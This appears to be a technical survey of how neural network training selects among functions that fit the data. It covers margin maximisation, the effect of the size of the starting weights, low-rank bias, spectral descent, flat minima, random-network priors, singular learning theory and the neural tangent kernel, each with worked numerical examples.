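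The optimiser matters too. In experiments by Soudry and colleagues on a small data set, gradient descent behaved as the theorem predicts, with or without momentum (which carries over part of the previous step), but Adam had not reached the maximum-margin direction even after two million passes. They also cite a proof that for AdaGrad, a relative of Adam, the limit can depend on the starting weights and the step size. Suppose the earlier input (1, 2) has the label +1. Maximising the margin for the L2, L1 and L∞ norms gives the directions (1, 2), (0, 1) and (1, 1) respectively. Their scores at (2, −1) are 0, −1 and +1, so the predicted class depends on the norm.

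### Margins in nonlinear networks

Part of this carries over to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by *c* multiplies the output by *c*ᴸ for some fixed *L*. A network is homogeneous if it uses the ReLU operation (setting negative values to zero) and has no bias terms, the constants that many networks add in each layer. *L* is then the number of layers. The network's normalised margin is its smallest score on any training example divided by |θ|ᴸ, where θ stands for all the parameters. Scores count as positive when they favour the right label and negative when they favour the wrong one.

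Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that once the network classifies all the training data correctly with a small enough loss, a slightly smoothed version of its normalised margin never decreases. They also proved that any direction the parameters settle into is a stationary point of the margin problem, which is to find the smallest parameters that give every training example a score of at least 1. Their proof for ReLU networks assumes gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

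At a stationary point, no small change improves the solution to first order. This guarantees the best solution for a linear model, but not for a network. For example, suppose a ReLU network with two hidden units and positive output weights is trained on the inputs (1, 0) and (−0.28, 0.96), both labeled +1. If each unit's weights start out pointing at a different input, each unit is inactive on the other input and stays inactive on it throughout training.

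The network settles into a direction with a normalised margin of 1/4. A single unit pointing along (0.6, 0.8), between the two inputs, would give a margin of 0.3. Both solutions are stationary points. If we scale them to score exactly 1 on the training inputs, the first outputs 1 at the untested input (1, −1) and the second outputs 0.

Lyu and Li state that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the largest margin without further assumptions. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that a stationary point is not always even a local optimum, although it is in some special cases. The theorem therefore narrows down the possible functions but does not identify one, so predicting outputs on new inputs requires knowing which stationary point training reached.

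### Large and small starting weights

In linear regression, the starting weights matter because they already make predictions. In a network with more than one layer, the size of the starting weights matters even if the network's output is zero everywhere at the start. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked this out for a diagonal linear network, which computes a weighted sum of the features with each weight β*ᵢ* written as a difference of two squares:

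β*ᵢ* = *a*ᵢ² − *b*ᵢ²

All the *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ start at the same value α, so every β*ᵢ* starts at zero. Under gradient flow with squared loss, if the network reaches a perfect fit, it is the one that minimises

*Q*(β) = α² × [*q*(β₁/α²) + *q*(β₂/α²) + …], with *q*(*z*) = 2 − √(4 + *z*²) + *z* × arcsinh(*z*/2)

For large α this penalty behaves like the sum of squares, and for small α like the sum of absolute values. Applied to the training input (1, 2) with label 5, the formula gives:

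| Starting size α | Learned weights | Prediction at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | −2.11 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | −2.46 |

The gradient for *a*ᵢ contains *a*ᵢ as a factor, so small parameters grow in proportion to their current size. The second feature has the steeper gradient, and when α is small, its parameter grows many times over before the first has changed much. When α is large, fitting the data changes the parameters by only a small fraction, and the network behaves almost like an ordinary linear model.

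Training is called lazy when a network's internal features stay nearly fixed, and rich when the data reshape them. Very wide networks can train lazily, and a fixed kernel, which measures similarity between inputs, then describes what they learn.

Which of the two solutions is better depends on the problem. If only *r* of *d* features affect the label, the L1 solution needs on the order of *r* × ln *d* examples, while the L2 solution needs on the order of *d*. Woodworth and colleagues also found that α may have to be exponentially small before the L1 description is accurate, whereas a moderately large α is enough for the L2 description. At practical starting sizes, the trained solution may therefore lie between the two, where neither norm predicts it correctly.

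### Low rank, and a case that no norm explains

Networks with several outputs have another kind of bias. Researchers often study it through matrix completion, in which a learner sees some entries of a table of numbers and must predict the rest. If the learner writes the table as a product of two matrices and trains both by gradient descent, it is training a two-layer linear network.

Any matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each with rows that are all multiples of a single row. The singular values are the strengths of these pieces, the rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. If a table has first row 1, 2 and second row 2, ?, only 4 gives it rank one, while 1 minimises the nuclear norm and 0 minimises the sum of the squared entries.

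Gunasekar and colleagues observed that gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find matrices of low rank, and conjectured that it minimises the nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues later conjectured that no norm describes the bias. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, confirmed this using a matrix whose first row is ?, 1 and whose second row is 1, 0, where ? is the missing entry. Minimising any norm would keep that entry within a fixed range, and minimising the common ones would make it 0. But with probability at least one half over the random starting weights, gradient flow makes the entry grow without limit as the loss approaches zero.

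This happens because, under the conditions of the proof, the table's determinant never changes sign during training. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc*, and every perfect fit has a determinant of −1. If the determinant starts positive, *ad* must stay above *bc* as *b* and *c* approach 1 and *d* approaches 0. So when *d* has fallen to 0.01, *a* must be about 100 or more. As *a* grows, one singular value grows with it and the other shrinks towards zero, so the table gets closer to rank one.

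Razin and Cohen therefore suggest that gradient descent minimises rank rather than a norm. They found the same tendency in experiments with tensors (tables with more than two dimensions), which correspond to a certain type of nonlinear network. Low rank is a useful guide, but it is less exact than the minimum-norm rule. In this table, it implies that the missing entry will be large but not whether it will be positive or negative.

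### Muon and spectral descent

Muon is a prominent optimiser for training large networks. In idealised form, it sets all the non-zero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to 1, so that weak and strong directions receive steps of equal size. On separable data, this spectral descent also maximises a margin, but it measures the size of the weights by their largest singular value.

That description does not always determine the function, because several matrices can be equally good by this measure. The L∞ norm has the same problem. If the training input is (1, 0) and the label is 5, the first weight must be 5, but the second can be anything from −5 to 5 without changing the norm.

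*Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) works out which solution spectral descent selects in one family of problems. Each input is a matrix containing a signal shared by its class and a "shortcut", a pattern unique to that example. The shortcuts let a model memorise wrong labels but are useless on new inputs. In one simulation, 45 of the 100 training labels were wrong, and both optimisers fitted all of them in one step.

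When all the shortcuts shared one direction, spectral descent was almost perfect on new inputs and gradient descent was close to guessing. Gradient descent did much better than spectral descent when the shortcuts were spread over many directions and nothing else changed. These differences would not have been visible in the training scores.

When training stops also matters. Braun and colleagues proved that a single step of spectral descent can fit the wrong labels and still generalise well, but further training can lead to a much worse solution. If the shortcuts are exactly perpendicular to one another, the shared signal disappears from the limiting direction, whereas tiny random overlaps between them preserve enough of it to be useful. These results show that knowing which optimiser was used is not enough to predict the outcome, but they concern linear classifiers trained on all the data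 at once, so they do not show how Muon behaves in a large network.

### Step size and flat minima

Most of these theorems assume very small steps. Larger steps add another bias, because gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum where the loss curves too sharply. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½*hz*², where *z* is the distance from the minimum along one direction and *h* is the curvature. A step of size η replaces *z* with (1 − η*h*)*z*, which is closer to zero only if *h* is less than 2/η. This limit falls as the step size grows, so larger steps rule out more of the sharp minima.

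In the linear regression example the curvature is 5 at every interpolator, so the step size cannot favour one over another. In the diagonal network it can, because the curvature varies between interpolators. If all the *b*ᵢ are zero, the curvature at an interpolator with non-negative weights is 4 × (β₁ + 4β₂), which is 36 at (1, 2), 40 at (0, 2.5) and about 33 at (5/3, 5/3). With a step size of 0.07, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is below about 29, which rules out all three. The flattest solution is (5, 0), with a curvature of 20, and it predicts 10 at (2, −1).

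However, parameter settings that compute the same function can differ in flatness. A network that multiplies its input by 10 and then by 0.1 computes the same function as one that multiplies by 1 twice, but the curvature of its loss is about 50 times as large. Knowing that training found a flat minimum therefore may not be enough to predict what the network does on new inputs. In experiments on several architectures, the curvature rose during training until it reached about 2/η and then stayed near that value. This regime is known as the edge of stability, and the standard convergence proofs do not cover it.

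### When no penalty describes the bias

The training procedures above each implicitly minimise a penalty, but not all procedures do. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) proves this for a single ReLU neuron, which outputs *w* · *x* when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that some function *R* of the weights is always smallest, among the perfect fits, at the one that gradient flow reaches from zero. Then *R* must have the same value for all non-zero weights, so it cannot be used to predict which of them gradient flow will reach.

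Part of the difficulty comes from examples with the label 0. The neuron fits such an example when *w* · *x* is zero or negative, and the example then stops affecting training. Multiplying the example's input by ten doesn't change which weights fit the data perfectly, but it strengthens the example's effect before that point, which can change where training ends. A penalty that depends only on the weights cannot account for this difference.

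The solution that gradient flow reaches can still be described approximately, because its weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits the data. This bound can still allow a wide range of outputs at a particular input. Vardi and Shamir proved a similar negative result for networks with one hidden layer, apart from a known relation between the sizes of the weights in successive layers.

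Where theory gives no formula for the bias, researchers can try to estimate it from training runs. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the gradient of a loss plus a penalty is zero at its minimum. If training stops where the gradient of the loss alone is not zero, the gradient of the supposed penalty must cancel it. The researchers choose a family of candidate penalties and find the one whose gradient comes closest to doing so. A second version compares the steps taken during training with those that the loss alone would produce.

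The method recovered penalties that the researchers had added themselves, except where these were very weak or very strong. It also recovered the known effect of stopping early in linear regression. In the example with input (1, 2), stopping after *t* steps of size 0.1 gives exactly the weights that minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of squared weights, with

λ = 5 / (2ᵗ − 1)

The estimated penalty is 5 after one step and about 1.67 after two, and it falls towards zero as training continues. The weights still approach the minimum-norm solution rather than another interpolator, because of where training starts and the path it takes. This preference leaves no gradient to measure once the fit is perfect, so an estimated penalty of zero does not show that training has no implicit bias.

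Rudoler and colleagues also tested dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, in networks that classify handwritten digits. In theory, dropout in a linear model acts like a penalty on squared weights that adapts to the data. In the digit networks, a plain penalty on the sum of squared weights explained only a small part of the remaining gradient. When the researchers replaced dropout with the fitted penalty and retrained from the same starting weights, the new networks did not match the originals' test performance.

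## Functions that occupy more of parameter space

The results so far explain the selected function by the path that training takes, but a rival account explains it by how many settings of the network's parameters compute each function. Some functions have far more settings than others, so even if training ended at a random setting among those that fit the data, it would favour the functions with the most settings. The architecture would then mostly determine which function is selected, and the optimiser would mainly be a fast way to find a fit.

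### From parameters to functions

The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of a network's parameters the function that the network computes. The prior of a function *f*, written *P*(*f*), measures its share of parameter space. It is the probability that the network computes *f* when its parameters are drawn at random, usually from the distribution that engineers use to start training.

Even a single unit has an uneven prior. Suppose it takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. Both weights come from the same normal distribution around zero. The output at (0, 0) is always 0, and the other three outputs have these probabilities:

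| Outputs at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) | *P*(*f*) |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1/8 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/8 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1/8 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Now suppose the only training example is (1, 1) with label 1. Three functions with a positive prior fit it, and their priors add up to 1/2. Dividing each prior by that sum gives the posterior, the probabilities after seeing the data, which is 1/2 for the first function and 1/4 for each of the other two. The first function and one of the others output 1 at the untested input (1, 0), so a random fit outputs 1 there with probability 3/4. Exact data remove the functions that do not fit but do not change the ratios between the probabilities of the others.

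Starting from zero, gradient descent on the weighted sum raises both weights equally and always predicts 1 at (1, 0). So the two accounts can give different predictions even in a tiny case, and how much they differ in real networks is an open question.

### Random networks and simple functions

The Oxford physicist Ard Louis and his colleagues studied the prior on Boolean functions of seven inputs. Such a function gives 0 or 1 for each of 2⁷ = 128 input combinations, so a string of 128 bits describes it completely. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such strings. If every function were equally likely, a hundred million random networks would almost certainly all compute different functions.

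Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, drew that many settings of a ten-layer network and found that a few functions came up again and again. These were the simple ones. The natural measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the string, but nobody can compute it in general. The researchers used a stand-in based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which counts roughly how many new patterns a reader meets in going through the string. With *K* for this complexity, the prior obeys

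*P*(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*aK* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants. This is only an upper limit. Complex functions are always rare, but a simple function can be rare too.

The number of functions also grows with complexity, roughly as 2ᴷ. If *a* is 1, this growth cancels the fall in each function's probability, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If *a* is 0.8, the functions of complexity 120 are together about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as those of complexity 20. A modest weakening of the bias can therefore make a random network far more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one.

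To test whether this matters for learning, Mingard and colleagues used networks with tanh, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU, because increasing the spread of their random weights weakens the bias towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity. They trained networks with a small and a large spread on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, the large-spread networks made many more errors, although their prior for the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times the average. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

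Bayes' rule can be used to predict how complex the learned functions will be. If a function is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, it fits *m* random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. Multiplying this by the function's prior gives its relative chance of being learned. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples about 0.12% of the time. It is still more likely to be learned than the target if its prior is more than about 850 times the target's, which is possible for a function about ten bits simpler when *a* is 1. For each of several targets and training-set sizes, the predicted spread of complexities was close to that of a thousand trained networks. With the small spread of weights, the most common learned function was typically simpler than the target. This suggests that, in untested situations, a network will tend to smooth over exceptions that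 its training data do not show.

The method needs discrete outputs, and for images the group could measure only some of the relevant quantities. Error on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 rose as the spread of the weights and the depth of the network increased. This agrees with the Boolean results but does not test the Bayesian prediction.

### How closely trained networks match random ones

In an earlier function-by-function comparison, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained between ten thousand and a million copies of each network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a related optimiser. They stopped each run when the network first fitted the training data, then recorded the labels it gave to a small test set, typically 100 items with two possible labels. They counted two networks as the same function if all those labels agreed. A test set of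 that size has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so repeated agreement is strong evidence that the runs share a bias towards the same functions.

The researchers then estimated how often random parameters that fit the training data would give the same labels. Direct sampling would have taken far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, which gives the exact prior of an infinitely wide network. The two sets of probabilities agreed well for several architectures, on digits, clothing images, film reviews and radar data. Posterior probabilities varied between functions by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training found functions in the tiny set with the highest probabilities. Changing the optimiser or the batch size slightly shifted the probabilities from training.

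The agreement was tested only on common functions, because functions with a low probability never appear in the sample. The networks were also wide, to keep the Gaussian process accurate, and infinitely wide networks of this kind do not learn new internal features. In his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) reports that optimisers approximate Bayesian sampling in wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down when networks learn features. He changes the 2020 answer to the question of whether SGD is a Bayesian sampler from "almost" to "depends on the neural network".

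### Whether the optimiser is needed

The volume hypothesis is the stronger claim that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the space. Chiang and colleagues proposed it in 2022 after an experiment with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. The networks found this way generalised about as well as trained ones.

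In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and found a flaw in it. They collected 2,000 small image networks that fitted 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, the trained networks averaged 83.6% on test images and the guessed ones 82.8%. Those weights were so large that the loss and its gradient became tiny as soon as the network fitted the data, which in effect stopped training early. With the standard scaling of the starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3%. The guessed networks' accuracy did not change, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network without bias terms does not change its classifications.

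Peleg and Hein also started training from guessed networks that already fitted the data, and training improved almost all of them. The good functions must therefore have occupied little of the parameter space that fitted the data, at least with so few examples.

Peleg and Hein then varied width and depth separately. Widening the layers improved the trained networks and increased their margins but barely changed the guessed networks. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Adding layers made guessed networks worse and trained networks worse or no better, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data. Guess and check cannot be used to test that case, because an unbiased guess has one chance in 2ⁿ of fitting *n* two-class examples, or about one in four billion for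 32, the largest training set they used.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) found a different effect of depth in matrix factorisation, where a learner writes an unknown low-rank table as a product of weight matrices. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as the matrices become wider, until it is no better than a random draw that ignores the data. They also proved that, for linear networks with a suitable normalisation, guess and check approaches perfect generalisation as the number of matrices grows. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments.

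The earlier table, with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), helps to explain both results. It has rank one only if the missing entry is 4. In a product of two very wide random matrices, each entry is a sum of many independent terms, and the four entries become nearly independent, so knowing three of them barely helps to predict the fourth. A product of many random matrices of fixed width is usually close to rank one, because its largest singular value outgrows the rest as more matrices are multiplied. Almost any such product that fits the three known entries has a fourth entry near 4.

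So gradient descent is provably necessary in some cases and unnecessary in others. These proofs are for simple models, though. An architecture's prior helps only if it suits the target, and in Peleg and Hein's image networks extra depth made guessing worse.

### What more data changes

Other experiments had supported the volume hypothesis with much larger training sets. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on images in ten classes. Even the smallest size allows 2 to the power of 76,000 networks, too many to check individually, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm takes a random walk, flipping a few weights at a time and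 avoiding combinations it has already visited often. How strongly it has to avoid a combination shows how many networks have it.

The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 to 600 images. This fits both earlier sets of results, although 600 images is a small training set and ordinary networks do not have binary weights. Pakman and colleagues also object to volume as a basic explanation. Whether a fit generalises depends on the true labels outside the training set, so fits that generalise cannot take up most of the space for every possible target. They prefer to start from the prior. If the target has prior probability *p*, guess and check needs at most 1/*p* draws on average, so it behaves like a learner choosing among about 1/*p* functions. The number of examples it needs grows like ln(1/*p*), whatever the number of parameters.

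Under strong assumptions, enough data make almost every fit exactly right. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, consider a network that can represent the true function exactly. Let *D* be the dimension of its parameter space and *D*₀ the dimension of the set of parameters that compute the true function everywhere. With probability 1, a random interpolator has no error at all once the number of examples reaches

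*D* − *D*₀ + 1

Roughly speaking, each new example removes a dimension from the set of parameters that fit the data, until only those that give the true function are left. Suppose a model predicts *abx* and the truth is 6*x*. The parameter space has two dimensions and the curve *ab* = 6 has one, so two examples are enough (in fact, one is). Extra parameters don't always require extra data. A third factor, as in *abcx*, adds a dimension to both the parameter space and the set of correct parameters, so two examples are still enough.

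This does not conflict with the result on wide factorisations, because Alexander and colleagues give the learner fewer measurements than table entries. The threshold for a very wide factorisation is one more than the number of entries.

This theorem would help a lot in predicting untested behaviour if its conditions held in practice, because it covers every input and not just the average case. But the labels must be free of noise, the network must be able to represent the true function, and its outputs must be analytic (given locally by a convergent power series), which excludes ReLU networks. For parameters within a distance *r* of an exact fit, Yoshida and colleagues prove only that the error is probably at most (*qr*)², where *q* is an upper bound on how fast the output changes with the parameters and can be very large in a deep network.

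More direct measurements show that when data are scarce, solutions that do worse on new data can occupy more volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, estimated volume by moving away from trained networks in 500 random directions and recording how far they could go before the training loss passed a threshold. A network trained on all 60,000 digits in a standard collection also fits a 1% sample of them. When the loss is measured only on that sample, this network occupies much less volume than one trained only on the sample, although it is far better on new digits. As the researchers added data, both kinds of solution shrank in volume, but the worse kind shrank faster.

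On two small problems, a spiral classification task and modular arithmetic, training instead found solutions with less volume than some alternatives. The volume estimates are also rough, because they count only points that a straight line from the solution can reach, and because in so many dimensions one unusually flat direction can dominate the result.

### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives an exact account of how volume and fit trade off as data accumulate. It applies to Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of choosing one. After *n* examples, the posterior density at a setting *w* is proportional to

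e^(−*n* × *L*(*w*)) × φ(*w*)

where *L* is the average training loss (here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label) and φ is the prior density. The weight of a region *U* of parameter space is the integral of this expression over *U*, written *Z*(*U*). Its free energy is −ln *Z*(*U*), so the region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability.

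The region's best solution, *u*, may be surrounded by others that are nearly as good. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above the loss at *u*. As ε shrinks, *V*(ε) falls like ε to the power λ, apart from logarithmic factors, where λ is called the local learning coefficient. Suppose the model has one parameter, at distance *z* from *u*. If the loss rises like *z*², the settings within about √ε of *u* count towards the volume, and λ is 1/2. If it rises like *z*⁴, those within about the fourth root of ε count, and λ is 1/4. When ε is one hundred-millionth, the second range is about a hundred times as wide as the first.

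In classical statistics, λ is half the number of parameters, because each parameter affects the model separately. For example, an excess loss of *a*² + *b*² gives λ = 1. A network that uses only the product of *a* and *b* may have an excess loss of (*ab*)², which gives λ = 1/2 where both are zero. Networks have a lot of this redundancy, so λ can be far below half the parameter count, and the theory treats a lower λ as simpler.

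After *n* examples, only settings with an excess loss of about 1/*n* or less keep much of their weight, and their volume is about *n*^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the central formula, which Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, set out for neural networks:

free energy of *U* ≈ *n* × *L*(*u*) + λ(*u*) × ln *n*

The first term penalises bad fit and the second penalises complexity. Since *n* grows faster than ln *n*, fit eventually matters more, but complexity can matter more until *n* is large.

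Suppose that a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one and a coefficient 50 lower. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple one is then

50 × ln *n* − 0.01 × *n*

and it changes sign where *n*/ln *n* = 5,000, at about 54,500 examples.

| Examples | Log-odds for the simple solution | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +360.5 | simple |
| 54,000 | +4.8 | simple, by about 126 to 1 |
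| 55,000 | −4.2 | complex, by about 70 to 1 |
| 100,000 | −424.4 | complex |

The preference flips within about a thousand examples. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which matter near the threshold because an omitted constant of 10 would move the threshold by about 1,100 examples. If the two losses were equal, the simple solution would always be preferred, by a factor of *n*⁵⁰.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that this matters for AI safety. Even if the intended behaviour fits the training data better than any other, a simpler solution that fits slightly worse can have almost all the probability with the amount of data available. The two solutions may behave similarly on the training distribution but very differently outside it.

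The coefficient also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, the expected excess loss on new data is about λ/*n* if the model can represent the true distribution. Like a test score, this loss is only an average over the training distribution.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The theory is exact for Bayesian learning, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, which does not necessarily reach the most probable parameters. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, and its connection to the stages of learning under stochastic gradient descent as only a conjecture.

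Researchers can estimate a trained network's local learning coefficient, λ, by starting at the trained parameters and taking gradient steps with added noise, while staying close to the starting point. They calculate λ from the average rise in loss over these steps, which reflects how quickly the loss increases around the solution. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), which tests such sampling methods, researchers have made these estimates in large networks, and changes in the coefficient during training correspond to qualitative changes in behaviour.

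In the most direct comparison with the formula, described by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues trained transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to solve regression problems from examples given in the input. A general solution had a lower estimated coefficient than one that relied on memorised problems. Training first approached the general solution and later moved to the memorising one, much as the posterior would as *n* grows. Only the order of the solutions can be matched, because nobody has a rule for converting training steps into a number of examples.

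Theory partly links parameter-space volume to the solutions that noisy training finds. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies how gradient descent with random noise moves among solutions that all fit the training data perfectly. The noise pulls the parameters towards the more singular solutions, and the pull grows without limit close to them. The result requires analytic functions, so ReLU networks would again need a separate theory.

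Predicting λ before training is harder still. Mathematicians have worked out λ for deep linear networks, but for three-layer nonlinear networks *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds. In larger networks, researchers estimate λ around a solution that training has already found. They would also need a list of the alternative solutions, with the loss and λ of each, to forecast which one training will find, and no such list exists for large networks.

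## Very wide networks as kernel methods

The fourth premise requires a description of the selected function precise enough to calculate its outputs on new inputs. Linear regression meets this requirement, and so does a nonlinear network if its hidden layers are very wide and training is lazy, meaning that its internal features stay nearly fixed. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, derived a formula for the trained network's output at every input by working out how training on one input changes the output at another.

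### How one example affects the output elsewhere

Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output, and let the loss be half the squared error. A training step on example *i* moves each parameter in proportion to the derivative of *f*(*xᵢ*) with respect to that parameter. The move then changes the output at another input *x* in proportion to the derivative of *f*(*x*) with respect to the same parameter. Adding up over all the parameters gives, for a small step size η,

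change in *f*(*x*) ≈ η × (*yᵢ* − *f*(*xᵢ*)) × *K*(*x*, *xᵢ*)

where *K*(*x*, *x*′) is the inner product of the parameter gradients at the two inputs. To compute it, multiply the two derivatives for each parameter and add up the products. This *K* is the neural tangent kernel. When it is large and positive, raising the output at one input also raises it at the other.

For a linear model, the kernel is *x* · *x*′. The earlier inputs (1, 2) and (2, −1) have a kernel value of 0, so training on the first never changed the prediction at the second.

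### Why the kernel barely changes in a wide network

The gradients depend on the parameters, so in general the kernel changes during training. Consider a network with one hidden layer of *m* units:

*f*(*x*) = (1/√*m*) × [*a*₁ σ(*w*₁ · *x*) + … + *a*ₘ σ(*w*ₘ · *x*)]

Here σ is the nonlinear operation, and all the parameters start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The kernel is then the average, over the *m* units, of

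σ(*w*ⱼ · *x*) σ(*w*ⱼ · *x*′) + *a*ⱼ² σ′(*w*ⱼ · *x*) σ′(*w*ⱼ · *x*′) (*x* · *x*′)

where σ′ is the slope of σ. An average over many independent units is close to its expected value, so different random seeds give nearly the same kernel.

Training hardly changes this average. Moving one parameter changes the output by about 1/√*m* times the distance moved. If the changes across all *m* units push the output in the same direction, each parameter needs to move by only about 1/√*m* to change the output by 1, because *m* × (1/√*m*) × (1/√*m*) = 1. With a million units, each parameter moves by about a thousandth, and the kernel changes by a similarly small amount.

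Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant during training in fully connected networks of any fixed depth, in the limit where the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and a smooth σ, which excludes ReLU. However, their experiments showed the same tendency in ReLU networks of depth four, where the kernel grew noticeably over 200 steps at a width of 500 and stayed almost fixed at 10,000. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the choice of σ and the spread of the starting parameters, so researchers can calculate it before training.

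### Calculating an untested output

With a fixed kernel, every training step adds multiples of *K*(*x*, *x*₁), …, *K*(*x*, *x*ₙ) to the output at *x*. The trained function must therefore have the form

*f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) + *c*₁ *K*(*x*, *x*₁) + … + *c*ₙ *K*(*x*, *x*ₙ)

where *f*₀ is the network's function before training. Fitting the *n* training labels exactly gives *n* equations for the *n* coefficients, and solving them gives the predictor:

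*f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) + *K*(*x*, *X*) *K*(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ (*y* − *f*₀(*X*))

Here *X* stands for all the training inputs. *K*(*x*, *X*) is the row of kernel values between *x* and each training input, and *K*(*X*, *X*) is the matrix of kernel values between every pair of training inputs. This matrix must be invertible.

Suppose there are two training inputs with the following made-up values:

| | Kernel with *x*₁ | Kernel with *x*₂ | Output before training | Label |
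|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| *x*₂ | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Untested *x* | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | unknown |

Training has to raise the output by 3 at *x*₁ and leave it unchanged at *x*₂, so 2*c*₁ + *c*₂ = 3 and *c*₁ + 2*c*₂ = 0. The solution is *c*₁ = 2 and *c*₂ = −1, and the trained network's output at the untested input is 0 + 1.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 2. The second example affects this output even though the network already fitted it, because correcting the first example alone would have changed the output at *x*₂.

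Another random seed would give different starting outputs. If all three were 0, the coefficients would be 3 and −2, and the prediction would be 2.5. The starting outputs average zero over many seeds, so 2.5 is also the average prediction, and individual networks' predictions vary around it. An engineer can still predict the output of a particular wide network by recording its starting outputs before training.

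Jacot and colleagues checked the predicted spread by training ten networks at each of two widths, 50 and 1,000, on four points of a circle. The average and spread of the learned functions were close to the infinite-width prediction even at width 50, but four points in two dimensions are an easy test.

### Which parts of the target come first

The kernel also determines how fast the network learns. If training steps are very small, the errors on the training examples change at a rate of −*K*(*X*, *X*) times the errors. An eigenvector of *K*(*X*, *X*) is a pattern of errors that this multiplication only rescales, by a factor called its eigenvalue, λ. Errors with that pattern shrink like e^(−λ*t*), where *t* is the step size times the number of steps.

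In the example, the patterns are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. The starting errors (3, 0) contain equal amounts of both. At *t* = 1, about 5% of the first pattern and 37% of the second remain. The network has nearly learned what the two corrections have in common, but much of the difference between them is still missing.

Eigenfunctions extend this idea from the training examples to the whole distribution of inputs. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between them, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves. Low-frequency waves usually have larger eigenvalues than high-frequency ones, so the network learns them first. This tendency is called spectral bias, a form of simplicity bias in which lower-frequency functions count as simpler. For example, if the eigenvalue fell with the square of the frequency, a wave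 with ten times the frequency would take a hundred times as long to learn.

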